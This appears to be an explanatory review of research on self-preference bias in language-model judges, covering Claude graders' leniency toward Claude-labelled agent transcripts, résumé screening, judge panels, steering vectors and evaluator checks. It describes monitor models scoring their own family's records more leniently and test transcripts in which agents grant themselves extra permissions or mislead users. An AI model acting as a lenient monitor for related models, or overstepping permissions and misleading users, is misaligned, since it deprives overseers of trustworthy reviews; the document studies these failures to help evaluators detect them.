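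A judge's preference for its own text matters when it scores text by several models. If model B is trained on model A's verdicts, B may learn to write like A, and B's scores may then rise even though its answers haven't improved.

There is less evidence for the whole loop than for its parts. In the 2024 self-revision experiments, GPT-4 gave its own translations higher marks as it revised them, though the translations did not measurably improve. However, the model was not being trained on the revised text. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a judge for bias before using its preferences in training.

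### Self-review and developers' own tests

Developers also use models to review the behaviour of related models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 was evaluated largely by itself or other Claude models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude reviewer might be too lenient if it recognises that it is reviewing another Claude model.

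To test this, Anthropic had models read records of an AI agent's work and score them for safety. In some records the agent misbehaved, for instance by giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another developer's model, but a small model that was not among the graders had produced them all.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more lenient scores to records labelled as Claude's, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient toward them in three of four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

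*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.1 invents tasks in which one of several options supposedly comes from the model under test, then scores how strongly that model favours itself. Among four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, as it had been in the company's earlier system card. It remained the least biased in nearly every version of the test, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much Opus 4.1 reasoned.

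The scorer in this test is itself a Claude model and is not blinded to which model it is testing. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores, but the comparison used only 40 transcripts covering 12 kinds of behaviour, so few of them can have been about self-preference.

Both tests measure the effect of attribution. Anthropic used records that the graders had not written, so that no grader could recognise its own work. A model that ignores labels may still miss its own mistakes. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any of these models, ranked its own unlabelled medical answers about one place higher than the other judges did.

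### Job applications

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied employers who screen applications with the same model that applicants use to write them. They took 2,245 résumés in 24 occupations from a website, all written before such tools were common. Nine models, most of them from 2024, each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, shown in random order without the rest of the résumé or a job description.

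The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. A bias of 82% therefore means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. Eight of the nine models favoured their own text over the applicant's, with biases between 26% and 98%. After a regression controlled for length, types of words and overlap with the rest of the résumé, the five largest models still had biases between 67% and 82%, while Mistral 7B's was 28% and Llama 3.2 3B's was 11.6%.

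The researchers also simulated shortlisting. In each run, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B chose four of ten résumés. Five had the applicants' own summaries, and five had summaries the model had written for the same people. Across 30 runs per occupation, the résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was widest in sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. Elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference between two selection rates, so these figures may be percentage points.

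This is good evidence that a model-written summary helped applicants with these judges, but weaker evidence that the summary had to come from the same model as the judge. The researchers did not have GPT-4o choose between a summary written by the applicant and one written by DeepSeek. When GPT-4o compared DeepSeek's summaries with its own, it chose DeepSeek's about 70% of the time, so an applicant facing GPT-4o might have done better using DeepSeek.

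After the controls, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama's by 15.5%, while Llama showed little preference for its own. None of the three models showed a statistically significant bias when compared with human verdicts on the same kind of pairs, but with only three annotators per comparison and 30 pairs each, the test could have detected only a large bias.

Differences in quality may also explain part of the models' preference for their own text over human text. The applicants' summaries ran from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models' had to be between 32 and 84 words, the middle half of that distribution. Counting types of words cannot fully measure how clear a summary is. But when people preferred the applicant's summary, the three model judges tested still chose their own, so quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

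When the models only polished the applicant's summary, the bias was smaller in general but still above 90% for some models.

### Panels of judges

Averaging the marks of a panel of judges dilutes any bias that only one of them has. If one of five judges gives its own text 5 extra points, the average rises by 1 point. The judges should not all come from the contestants' model families unless every contestant's family is represented, because a contestant with no judge from its family would not get these extra points. An organiser can instead bar judges from marking text from their own family, but must then correct for differences in leniency, since different judges mark different texts.

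Panels also correct errors if the judges make different ones. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Suppose instead that all five make the same error on 10% of items, and make enough independent errors on the rest to keep each judge's total at 20%. The majority is then wrong about 11% of the time, and adding more judges that share those errors cannot bring this below 10%.

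Real judges do share errors, as Goel's team found, and even the committee of five judges still passed GPT-5's failing code unusually often.

In the hiring study, Xu and colleagues formed panels of three by adding two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, to each large judge. They expected the small models to be worse at recognising the large judge's text and so to dilute its bias. They also tried telling judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. The table shows each judge's bias against human-written summaries. The last column gives the calculated bias of a panel whose two small models guess at random.

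| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Panel | Panel with two guessing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

Two panel members guessing at random would outvote the large judge only when both opposed it, which would happen a quarter of the time. That alone would halve the measured bias, so most of the panel's benefit could be noise. The researchers do not report whether the panel still chose the better summary.

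The instruction is based on the assumption that recognition causes the bias. Its effect does not show that this is true, because judges were also told to focus on content quality.

### One criterion at a time, and reasoning first

Yang and colleagues suspect that one stylistic cue can affect a judge's whole assessment of an answer. To reduce this effect, they have the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these five criteria wins overall.

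To measure the effect, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday prompts. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones in both orders:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{chooses own answer in both orders}) - P(\text{chooses a target answer in both orders})$$

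The second term is a baseline from pairs of equally good answers by other models, one of which serves as the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Its bias of 0.307 was the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

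Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for position bias, but it can't remove general preferences for a style, although they say it does. By their definition, each pair counts twice, with each answer as the target once, so the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge gives a consistent verdict, whichever answers it prefers. A judge that writes long answers and prefers long answers from any writer would therefore still seem to favour itself.

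The paper reports that the remedy reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four models with high bias. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so if 31.5% is the mean of the four reductions, the other three averaged only about 19%. The paper describes the original procedure both as scoring answers separately and as choosing between two answers, so it is hard to tell what the remedy changed.

Less consistent verdicts could also have lowered the bias, because both terms count only choices that stay the same when the order changes. The judges could still pick out clearly better answers after the change, but that does not show how consistent they were on close pairs.

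Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is meant to correct hasty mistakes. When Yang and colleagues asked judges to explain themselves first, the bias sometimes rose slightly. Gupta and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 less biased, but mainly because it more often declined to judge its own option. Declining is reasonable given the conflict of interest, but someone else then has to give the verdict.

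### Changing the judge's internal activity

Steering adds a fixed vector of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested steering, assuming that self-preference corresponds to a single direction in that activity. The judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's.

Three other models supplied the gold judgments. The researchers made one kind of vector by subtracting the judge's average activity during biased verdicts from its average activity during unbiased ones. They trained another kind directly to produce the desired verdict. They made both kinds with and without labels showing which summary was the judge's own. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on the gold judgments. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed.

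| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Trained vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal remedy would reverse all the votes in the first column and none in the others. The averaged vectors reversed nearly all of the judge's votes for itself, whether or not it deserved them. If a judge had cast 100 undeserved and 100 deserved votes for itself, the averaged vector without labels would have reversed 97 of the undeserved votes and 87 of the deserved ones. Fine-tuning would have reversed 49 of the undeserved votes and 11 of the deserved ones, although its training may have included the same examples.

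The researchers also tried warning the judge about its bias. They report that the warning reversed none of the undeserved votes but all of the deserved ones. This looks like a reporting error, since the judge had chosen its own summary in both cases.

People agreed with the gold judgments on 80.2% of pairs overall, but on only 43.8% of the pairs counted as bias. In more than half of those pairs, people agreed with the judge instead, so many of the corrections may have made the verdict worse.

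### Less bias or more noise

A judge that chooses at random has no self-preference, so a lower bias alone doesn't show that a remedy worked. The proxy-answer control of Roytburg and colleagues can distinguish a remedy that worked from one that made the judge guess, if researchers apply it before and after the remedy. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time. If a remedy lowers these rates to 45% and 25%, the judge has become more accurate but is just as partial. If the rates become 42% and 40%, most of the favouritism has gone. If both become 50%, the favouritism has gone because the judge is guessing.

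Reasoning is the only remedy above that has been tested this way, and the results differed by task. The studies of synonym replacement and the five-judge committee included related checks. The studies of the hiring remedies, steering and the separate criteria had no such control, so each of these remedies may have reduced confidence or consistency as well as bias.

### Checks for an evaluator today

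An evaluator can start by testing whether the judge can tell which answer is better, using pairs in which the difference is clear. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking picked the better answer in only 51% of such pairs, so its apparent bias is weak evidence of self-preference. The evaluator should also show every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes.

The next step is to score the same texts with judges from several families and recalculate the ranking without each judge in turn. If a model ranks lower without itself or a model from its family as a judge, the evaluator should not rely on that judge for comparisons involving the family. If a program or answer key can check some of the texts, the evaluator can compare how often the judge marks its own wrong answers as correct with how often it does so for other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

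For this comparison, an evaluator needs about 370 wrong answers of each kind to detect a difference between pass rates of 45% and 35% with 80% power, if the two samples are independent. Pairing answers to the same question can reduce that number.

Evaluators should leave model names out of the prompt. On a small sample, they can add correct and incorrect names to test whether these change the scores, which matters if the judge will see names in real use. Human reviewers are most useful on cases where the judge prefers its own text and the other judges disagree, because a random sample contains few of these cases and other models judge them unreliably.

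After adopting a remedy, an evaluator should repeat the checks and measure accuracy as well as bias. The evaluator should also repeat them whenever the provider updates the judge, because the new version may have different preferences even if its name hasn't changed.
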